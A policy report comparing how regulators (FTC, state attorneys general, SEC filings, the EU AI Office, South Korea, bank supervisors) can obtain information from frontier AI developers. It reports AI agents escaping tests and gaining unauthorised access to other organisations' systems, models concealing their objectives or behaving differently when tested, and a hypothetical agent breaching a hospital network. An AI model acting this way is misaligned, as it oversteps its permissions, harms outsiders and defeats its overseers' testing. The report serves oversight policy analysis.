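Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can also order companies to file written reports or answer specific questions, without first suspecting a violation. The FTC (2025) describes this as a general authority to gather information on a company's conduct, practices and management. In September 2025 it used 6(b) orders to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children. It could send every frontier developer the same questions about agents that escaped during tests and compare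 the answers. It cannot use these orders to compel testimony.

The FTC may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, but section 6 of the FTC Act lets it share them with federal and state law enforcement agencies. California's Attorney General could therefore receive such information, but Cal OES probably could not.

A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel one of its demands, normally within 20 days, or before the reply deadline if that is sooner. It must still comply with the parts it does not contest. The full Commission decides, according to the FTC's *A Brief Overview of the Federal Trade Commission's Investigative, Law Enforcement, and Rulemaking Authority*. According to National Law Review's *FTC CIDs, Motions to Quash and Properly Preserving Objections*, the FTC rarely grants these petitions, and they usually become public even if the investigation would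 otherwise have stayed confidential. A company that does not file one may lose the right to raise its objections in court.

A petition would have been especially awkward for Anthropic. If it received the demand on 14 October, the day the FTC sent it, the 20 days ended on 3 November, eight days after it published its prospectus and 16 days before its shares began trading. Investors could therefore have read the FTC's questions while deciding whether to buy.

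The FTC cannot fine a company for ignoring a demand. It has to ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court. A company that resists can therefore delay longer than it could in the EU, where the European Commission can impose the fine itself.

The FTC does not have to show much for a court to enforce its demands for information, though. When it investigated Church & Dwight, the maker of Trojan condoms, the company wanted to withhold information about products such as toothpaste and cat litter that appeared in the same documents as the condoms. According to the appeal decision on FindLaw, the district court found this information "reasonably relevant" and enforced the demand. A developer's safety records often cover released and unreleased models together, so the case would help the FTC argue that the developer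 cannot black out information about the unreleased ones.

### The FTC's 2026 investigation

On 30 September an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the potential safety risks of their products. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates its start to the summer.

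The FTC sent demands to the two companies on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the investigation as saying that each ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Lawyers building a deception case would want all of these to compare what a company told the public with its own records. For example, a company might have advertised a safeguard as reliable while its incident reports showed it had failed for weeks.

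On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said the agency had also sent such demands to people at other AI companies, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC also plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations. If these include outside evaluators, it could check a developer's account against the evaluators' own records.

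Curi suggests that the focus on Anthropic confirms the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. The warning has some basis. In August a federal district court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models, although in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The FTC's demand to Anthropic is weaker evidence of disproportionate scrutiny, because OpenAI received a similar one the same day.

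FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs the White House AI task force, which set the deadline for the accord's outside auditors. Ferguson has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Executives who expect hostile treatment will probably let their lawyers answer subpoenas as narrowly as the law allows.

### State attorneys general

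Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and attorneys general can usually demand documents and testimony before they sue. In California, Government Code sections 11180 and following let the Attorney General issue subpoenas and written questions during an investigation. If the recipient refuses, the Attorney General can ask a state court to order compliance, and disobeying that order is contempt. These powers should let the Attorney General demand the records behind a developer's SB 53 filings, which Cal OES cannot do.

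Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena during the inquiry into OpenAI that led to California's lawsuit in November. The state learned from the inquiry how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents but, according to Bonta, not the details of dozens of the incidents. A subpoena may therefore give regulators a count of incidents long before it gives them the records.

Lawsuits can also give states access to information, because each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under a judge's supervision. Walker reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI on 28 September. In that case, the attorney general cited an Axios report that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents. On 14 October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly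 misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. States often have to start from news reports because most receive no filings from developers.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on 1 June 2026 and published the full document on 26 October. The SEC therefore had a version almost five months before any AI regulator could read it.

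About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 are about risk, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. In July the company had counted three affected organisations rather than models, so it is unclear from the two figures whether it had found more incidents since.

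Anthropic also wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". It warned that if they behaved badly in that work, they could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or the training of later models. It added that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. It told investors that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

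No AI law required Anthropic to publish these statements, and anything it files with Cal OES or the AI Office on the same subjects is confidential.

The company had volunteered some of this before. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. But a blog post carries less legal risk than a registration statement. Investors who buy shares can sue over a false statement or misleading omission of a material fact in one, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive. A material fact is one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

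Officials should still read the warnings carefully, because lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of to protect the company from such suits. The word "could" may describe a remote possibility or something that has already happened. In a 2021 case against Google's parent, Alphabet, a federal appeals court ruled that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Officials can therefore reasonably ask a developer whether an event it warned about has occurred.

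The SEC does not check the contents of a prospectus for accuracy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has judged the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy. SEC staff do review draft registration statements and send the company comments. The SEC normally publishes these letters and the company's replies at least 20 business days after the statement takes effect. Anthropic's could appear from about mid-December, and may show whether the staff asked for more detail about the security incidents.

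Readers disagree about how candid the prospectus is. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows AI safety, finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Both judgements are plausible, because Mills compares Anthropic with other companies going public and Mowshowitz compares the prospectus with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This would matter to a regulator because it suggests how much pressure there will be to use new models internally before testing is finished.

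### What continuing reports will add

Now that it is listed, Anthropic must file quarterly and annual reports, with the first annual report due by the end of March 2027. In these reports, the company must describe material legal proceedings, including any it knows a government is contemplating, so investors and other regulators may learn of an investigation that the responsible agency has not announced. It must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material.

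The company decides whether an incident is material, with investors in mind. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If an escaped agent caused $10 million of damage, that would be about 0.06% of one quarter's revenue. The company might still disclose the incident, because lawyers also consider reputation and the risk of prosecution. But a safety regulator would want to hear about an escape even if it caused no financial loss. Alphabet and Microsoft, which earn most of their money from other products, could more easily decide that a failure in an AI test is not material. A developer that stays private does not have to file these reports.

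### Where general powers run out

The FTC has to connect its demands to a possible violation, usually an unfair or deceptive practice. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. If a developer privately trained a dangerous model, said nothing about it and kept it under control, it would not have deceived or harmed anyone. As under SB 53, publishing detailed safety promises also exposes a company to more legal risk than publishing vague ones.

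Agencies also tend to use these powers late. The FTC sent its demands 85 days after OpenAI's 21 July disclosure, although it had already opened its investigation by then. Companies have to preserve relevant records only once they expect an investigation, so the records of an incident that nobody noticed may be gone.

The people asking the questions at the FTC and in attorneys general's offices are mostly lawyers, and neither has a standing team that tests frontier models, as CAISI and AISI do. The statute on civil investigative demands also allows only the witness, their lawyer, the officer taking the testimony and a stenographer to attend when a witness testifies. An outside engineer who could spot an evasive answer would have to help beforehand or read the transcript afterwards. CAISI could advise the FTC, though developers might then be less open with CAISI.

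The FTC can sometimes turn one investigation into lasting oversight through a settlement. Its 2019 order against Facebook, now Meta, required independent assessments of the company's privacy programme and quarterly certifications of compliance from Mark Zuckerberg. A similar order against an AI developer could require regular outside reviews of how the developer contains its models during tests, with reports to the FTC. The company would have to agree to the order or a court would have to impose it, and it would bind only that company.

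## How far AI regulators' powers fall short of bank supervision

A settlement like Facebook's lets the FTC monitor one company for years, but only after the agency has accused it of wrongdoing. Bank supervisors monitor every large bank continuously and do not need to suspect wrongdoing. Governments gave them these powers because banks, much like AI developers, know far more about their own risks than officials do, and outsiders bear much of the harm when these firms fail.

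In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks such as JPMorgan Chase, and the Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area.

### What US bank examiners can see

Under 12 U.S.C. § 481, OCC examiners may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank". They can question its officers and agents under oath, and examine its affiliates as far as necessary to show how they affect the bank. If an affiliate refuses, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day and could forfeit its rights as a national bank. The AI Office, by contrast, must tie each request under Article 91 of the AI Act to a duty, and a developer can dispute the connection. A bank has little room for that argument, because "all the affairs" covers almost any record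 it keeps.

The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1820* requires a full-scope on-site examination of each insured bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for well-run banks with less than $3 billion in assets. This regular schedule is almost as valuable as the power to examine. A routine visit does not suggest to the bank that somebody has complained, whereas an unexpected request to an AI developer may lead its managers to look for the employee who complained. Examiners who visit regularly can also find problems that nobody has reported.

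Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1844*, the Federal Reserve can require a holding company and its subsidiaries to report under oath on their finances and on their "systems for monitoring and controlling financial and operating risks". It can also examine every subsidiary, take testimony and subpoena documents. Wilfully refusing is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Under the EU, California and New York AI laws, the penalties for withholding information are financial and fall on the company, not on the executive who decides to withhold it.

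The largest banks also send data on a fixed schedule, in formats that the regulators design:

| Filing | What it contains | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Call Report | A bank's balance sheet, income and bad loans | Quarterly |
| FR Y-9C | The same kind of data for the whole holding company | Quarterly |
| FR Y-14 | Detailed data on loans, trading and revenue, for stress tests | Monthly, quarterly and yearly |
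| FR 2052a | Cash, funding and collateral | Every business day for the largest banks |

Each of these banks sends the Federal Reserve a liquidity report every business day, while a large AI developer sends Cal OES one summary a quarter, in a form it chooses. Officials can compare the banks' reports line by line, across banks or from one day to the next, but two developers' summaries may have only their subject in common.

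At the biggest banks, the OCC and the Federal Reserve assign teams of examiners who work on one bank all year, often in its offices. In May 2012 the New York Times reported that roughly 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 OCC staff were working inside JPMorgan Chase.

### Privileged documents

US bank regulators say they can demand confidential legal advice, which companies can normally withhold from the government. In 1997 guidance, the Federal Reserve told examiners that they may review all the books and records on a bank's premises. Seven law firms dispute this in a memorandum, NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*. They argue that a statute removes attorney-client privilege only if Congress says so expressly, and note that the 1997 guidance left the question to the courts. These firms advise banks, so they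 have an interest in the answer, but they are right that the statutes do not mention privilege.

Banks often hand over the documents anyway, partly because they have to keep working with their examiners. Congress made this less risky in 2006 with section 1828(x), which lets a bank give privileged material to its regulator without losing the privilege against anyone else. A bank can therefore show examiners its lawyers' account of a failure without having to show it to customers suing over it. According to JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, bank regulators can also interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full.

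No equivalent rule covers AI developers in California. If a developer gave Cal OES its lawyers' analysis of an AI agent's escape, people suing the company could argue that it had waived privilege, so its safest course is to send only what the law requires.

New York may be different because its bank supervisor, the Department of Financial Services, will house the RAISE Act office. Section 1828(x) protects information that "any person" submits to a state bank supervisor in the course of supervision or regulation, so a developer could argue that it covers what the developer files with the department. A court might well decide that Congress meant to cover only bank supervision, but the argument could make some companies more willing to share a frank analysis.

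### The ECB's powers

Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013 gives the ECB similar powers over banks in the euro area. Under Article 10 it can require "all information that is necessary" for its tasks. The AI Office must also meet a necessity test, so the legal standard explains little of the difference between their powers. The ECB can require information at recurring intervals and in a set format. It can also request information from a bank's staff and from companies that work for the bank, such as a cloud provider, while Article 91 of the AI Act covers only the model's provider. None of those the ECB asks can withhold information on grounds of professional secrecy.

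Articles 11 and 12 let the ECB examine and copy a bank's records, ask any member of staff for an explanation and inspect its premises. The ECB can arrive unannounced if the inspection would otherwise fail. Article 13 lets a national judge check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but the judge cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

Almost the same safeguard applies when the AI Office inspects a company under Article 75a of the AI Act. So EU lawmakers had a version of the bank supervisor's power of entry available, but they gave it to the AI Office for chatbots and other AI systems, not for the models they run on.

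The ECB can also act earlier than the AI Office. A bank needs authorisation before it opens, and the ECB can withdraw that authorisation. The ECB can order changes when it has evidence that a bank is likely to break the rules within the next 12 months, and it can remove members of the bank's management. The AI Office, by contrast, must evaluate a model before it can order the provider to reduce a systemic risk.

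### Cuts to US supervision

American bank supervision is shrinking. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that the supervision and regulation division would fall from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). The cut is much deeper than the 10% the Federal Reserve planned for its whole workforce by 2027, Banking Dive noted. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in a speech that the cut would make supervisors slower and weaker in responding to risks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025).

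Bowman had finished reorganising the division by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026). In October the Federal Reserve announced that it would divide bank supervision into five regions, each under one leader. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Fed also plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards.

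These changes affect the comparison less than they may seem to. The job cuts fall on the division in Washington, while most examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks. Higher thresholds would spare some middle-sized banks, but the largest would still face the toughest standards. A statute requires the yearly on-site examination, so the Federal Reserve cannot drop it by reorganising. Even so, a regulator with fewer experienced staff will see less, even if its legal powers are broad. Barr said the capacity that the cuts would reduce had taken nearly a decade to build.

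### The seven questions

The table compares the regimes on the questions from the start of the report. The EU column covers the AI Office's powers over models, which are narrower in some respects than its powers over AI systems.

| Question | EU AI Office | California and New York | CAISSI and AISI | FTC | Bank supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which firms? | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Those that agree | Almost any business | All insured US banks; the ECB directly supervises the euro area's largest |
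| What does it show? | Documents, written answers and the model | The developer's own summaries and reports | The model, and whatever else the developer offers | Documents and sworn testimony | Records, systems and staff, on site |
| At what point? | Disputed before release | From the start of training, though most filings come later | Often before release | When officials can point to a possible violation | From the application to open until closure |
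| Who starts it? | The provider by filing, or the Commission | The developer | Either side, but the developer must agree | The FTC | The supervisor, at least once a year in the US |
| What does refusal cost? | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations in New York | No fine | Contempt, after a court order | In the US, up to a year in prison; in the euro area, fines of up to 10% of turnover for breaking banking rules |
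| Who checks the answer? | A small unit that can test the model | Nobody routinely | Their own testers | Lawyers, who can question witnesses under oath | Examiners inside the bank |
| Whom may it tell? | National AI authorities, and foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements | California: other government bodies, for incident reports only; New York: other government bodies, at its discretion | Depends on the agreement | Federal and state law enforcement | Other bank supervisors |

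The gap with bank supervision is widest on the fourth question. In every AI regime, regulators get information only when a developer files it or when officials already have a reason to ask. No AI regulator has to visit a developer, or even write to one, by a particular date.

Bank supervisors also have to cooperate more closely than AI regulators do. The U.S. Code requires the Federal Reserve to rely on other agencies' examination reports as far as possible, so that banks do not have to answer the same question twice. California officials have no right to see the information the EU AI Office holds on the same model.

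### South Korea's right to inspect

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, comes closer to bank supervision. Under Article 40, the Minister of Science and ICT can order an AI company to hand over material if the ministry discovers or suspects a violation of certain duties, or receives a complaint about one. The minister can also send officials to the company's offices to examine its books and documents. The duties include managing the risks of models above a compute threshold, which the government set at 10²⁶ operations.

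Korean officials have a right of entry that covers the largest models, a power the AI Office lacks. But they can use it only on suspicion or after a complaint, so it does not lead to regular visits. It is also of limited use against companies whose engineers and servers are in California, because they cannot enter offices there.

The penalties are small. As enacted, the Act sets a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, for offences such as ignoring a corrective order, but the fine does not cover refusing to let inspectors in. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine would not make a developer cooperate, though it would probably do so to protect its reputation and keep its Korean customers.

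American bank law extends supervision across borders. A foreign bank cannot get deposit insurance for a US branch until it agrees in writing to let American officials examine its affiliates, according to the U.S. Code. South Korea or the EU could require a similar agreement from a foreign developer before it sells a model there. The developer's own government might object, and the US government probably would.

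### People

In July 2026 the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Days later, McNeil reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures may describe the same team, or the 38 may be additional, for a total of 74. The figure of 160 by 2030 that Christoph cites is only a recommendation by Pour Demain.

AISI has said it has more than 100 technical staff, so it is probably larger than the EU unit on either count. CAISI and Cal OES do not appear to have published how many people work on frontier models, though CAISI's 40 evaluations by May 2026 suggest a team of some size. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to employ anyone who understands how developers test a model.

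The Code's drafters expected at most 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties. If 36 people divided their time equally among that many, each provider would get the equivalent of 2.4 people. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase had about 110 examiners assigned to it alone. Even the 160 staff that Pour Demain recommends would come to about 11 per provider.

The bank was much larger, however, with about 260,000 employees, or some 2,400 per examiner. A developer with 5,000 employees and 2.4 officials would have about 2,100 employees per official, a slightly better ratio. The AI Office is therefore not especially small for the number of people it has to watch. But a few thousand people can now build a model capable of large-scale harm, and a team of two cannot read evaluation transcripts, follow security incidents and test new releases at the same time.

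### One incident under every regime

Suppose an American developer had $3 billion in revenue last year. It signed the Code of Practice, sells older models in the EU and has trained a new one with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has not released the new model, but its engineers use agents built on it. On Monday 1 March 2027 the company discovers that one of these agents has broken into the network of a Belgian hospital. Staff lost access to medication records, and a patient was seriously injured. The company contains the agent and resolves the incident by 15 March.

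The company counts as a large frontier developer in both states, so it has to report in each. The table shows what each body would know if the company met its deadlines and did no more.

| Body | Day 1 (2 March) | Day 15 (16 March) | Day 90 (30 May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Nothing | Initial report under the Code, due on 6 March: the harm, the chain of events and the response | Updates and a final report, due on 14 May |
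| New York's office | Nothing | Initial report, due on 4 March | The same report, unless New York has made rules that require more |
| Cal OES | Nothing, unless the company chose it for a warning of imminent danger to life | A short description, due that day | The same description, and perhaps a summary of risks from internal use |
| CAISSI and AISI | Results of any earlier tests | The model, if the company offers it | Their own new test results, if it did |
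| FTC and state attorneys general | Nothing | What the press has reported | Perhaps the first documents, if they have sent a demand |

The EU row looks the strongest, but it depends on the company accepting that its commitments cover an unreleased model. If the company refused to report, the office would have to send an Article 91 request, and a dispute over whether the Act applies before release could easily last more than 90 days.

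The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires essential services such as hospitals to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. Belgian cybersecurity officials could therefore hear of the attack from the hospital before any AI regulator did, without knowing that an AI agent had carried it out.

By 16 March the three regulators with filings would each hold a report written by the company, New York's after three days, the EU's after five and California's after up to 15. If the company blamed a contractor's mistake in the March reports but later blamed a fault that engineers had noticed in January in its final report to the EU, an official with all three offices' reports would know to ask why the explanation had changed. But no rule requires the offices to compare their reports.

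None of the regulators could see why the company had let its engineers use the model before securing it. The AI Office could ask for the records if the narrow reading of the Act is wrong, and the California Attorney General could subpoena them. Cal OES and New York's office could only read what they were sent. If the company announced the incident on 1 March and the FTC moved as quickly as it did after OpenAI's disclosure, the FTC would send a demand on about 25 May.

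Penalties for withholding information are much lower in the United States than in Europe. A company with $3 billion in revenue would face a maximum penalty of $1 million, or about 0.03% of its revenue, for a first failure to report in either state. The European Commission could fine it up to 3%, or $90 million, for a misleading reply to a request for information. The ECB's ceiling for a bank with the same revenue would be 10%, or $300 million.

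### A comparable event at a bank

Suppose a US bank tests a new trading program that escapes its test environment and disrupts another firm's payments. The bank must notify its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. Examiners can arrive the next morning. By day 15 they could have copied the logs, read the bank's earlier risk reviews and questioned the engineers under oath. By day 90 they might have ordered the bank to change how it tests software. They do not have to settle whether the program was on the market, because they can examine any of the bank's affairs.

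A bank with $3 billion in revenue is a mid-sized regional bank, so it would have a much smaller team of examiners than JPMorgan Chase. But those examiners would know the bank's managers and systems before the incident, an advantage no AI regulator has.

Bank examiners can still miss things. In early 2012, traders at JPMorgan Chase's London office built up very large positions in credit derivatives, which lost the bank more than $6 billion. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had left data on the portfolio out of its routine reports to the OCC and had answered the regulator's questions with blanket assurances. The OCC learned how large the trades were from press reports in April, even though it had staff inside the bank. Fifteen days after those reports, it still had no accurate account of the losses.

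The difference is that the OCC could then demand the emails and valuations, and the bank could not object that the trades fell outside the law's scope.

### Where AI regulators can see more

AI regulators have one advantage over bank supervisors in that they can run the system that concerns them. An examiner cannot rerun a bank's worst year with different managers. The Federal Reserve's stress tests use a statistical model of a bank to estimate how it would cope with a deep recession. A tester with access to an AI model can try the actual product thousands of times, with and without its safeguards, changing one detail each time.

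Testing a model directly is especially useful for detecting rare behaviour. If a model tries to deceive its testers in 1% of runs, 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with about 5% for the five random samples in a Model Report. Testers can also put the same questions to two companies' models on the same afternoon. Because a stored copy of the weights does not change, in December they can still examine the exact model that caused an incident in March.

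After the July 2026 incident, AISI recreated the test in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked real people, whereas a bank supervisor investigating a rogue trader has to rely on records and on what people remember.

The advantage of being able to test models has limits. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a model that passes may still behave badly in use. Testing a model also does not examine the company that built it. Running OpenAI's models on government computers would not have revealed the flaw through which the models escaped, but an examiner reviewing OpenAI's network might have found it.

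The public can also see more of some developers than of any bank. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which allowed the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework. Bank regulators keep their examination reports confidential, so customers cannot make similar complaints about the findings. Under the U.S. Code, the Comptroller can publish a report if a bank has ignored its recommendations for 120 days, but must first give 90 days' notice.

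### No equivalent of a capital ratio

Critics of the comparison point out that bank supervisors can check a bank's capital ratio. Capital is roughly the money a bank's owners would lose before its depositors lost any. A bank with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 12%, which an examiner can compare with the legal minimum and with other banks' ratios. There is no agreed measure of the chance that a model will escape or help build a weapon, so an examiner at a developer might have little to measure and could end up checking paperwork.

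Congress gave examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency their power in 1864, but US regulators did not set explicit numerical capital minimums until 1981. For more than a century before then, examiners judged whether a bank was sound by reading its books and questioning its managers. They still do much of this, and the Federal Reserve's examinations also cover a bank's systems for controlling risk.

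Risk figures can also mislead. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new formula for calculating the risk of its London portfolio, and the reported risk fell by about half while the traders kept buying. An examiner at an AI developer could begin with questions that don't depend on ratios, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised, who saw the results and whether anyone objected.

### The Fourth Amendment

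The US Constitution's limits on warrantless searches also protect businesses. The Supreme Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but interprets it narrowly. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), it listed only four such industries (alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. AI developers, which had almost no specific rules until 2025, would have trouble qualifying for the exception. Banks, by contrast, operate under a government charter or licence and have long accepted examination in return.

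A law could simply require a warrant for inspections. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need one if the owner refuses them entry, but that they can get one without evidence of a specific violation by showing that they chose the business under a neutral plan. A rule that officials visit every large developer once a year looks like such a plan. The warrant would add some delay, and a judge could stop an inspection that went too far.

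A legislature that wanted to avoid the question could also give Cal OES the power to demand documents, with court review before any penalty. Cal OES would then have much more power than it has now, though much less than the power to conduct on-site examinations.

### Developers' secrets

A regulator that collected every developer's weights, test results and security plans would be an obvious target for spies, and stolen weights could do more harm than stolen bank data. In 2025 the OCC, a US bank regulator, disclosed that intruders had gained access to its officials' emails, which included sensitive information about banks. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had been reading the emails for more than a year, and that some large banks then stopped sending the agency files electronically.

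On-site examination answers much of this objection, because officials can read sensitive files on the company's own machines and take away only their notes. The current EU approach is arguably riskier, because the AI Office has no right to enter a model provider's premises and must ask the provider to send documents to Brussels or open up its systems remotely. Examiners could still leak or sell what they saw, so they would need security clearances and limits on what any one of them could read.

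### Capture

Examiners who work in a bank for years may come to see its problems as the bank does, or hope for a job there. Because of this risk, US law bars certain senior examiners from taking certain jobs at a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the agency, according to PolicyRisk's *Administration of Corporation*, a summary of the statute. If they break this rule, the agency can bar them from banking for up to five years and seek a penalty of up to $250,000.

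The risk of examiners growing too close to the companies they supervise would be greater in AI than in banking. Only a few companies build frontier models, they pay far more than governments do, and many of the people who can test a model learned how at one of them. A one-year ban on examiners joining companies they have supervised might put off the recruits an agency needs. Moving examiners between developers every two or three years would help, as would having people from different agencies review their findings.

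Keeping examiners out of AI companies does not prevent regulatory capture. CAISI and AISI already depend on the goodwill of the companies they test, whereas an examiner with a legal right of entry can write a harsh report and still return the following year.

Supervisors can also fail without being captured. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 open findings against it, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Fed examiners had found many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them.
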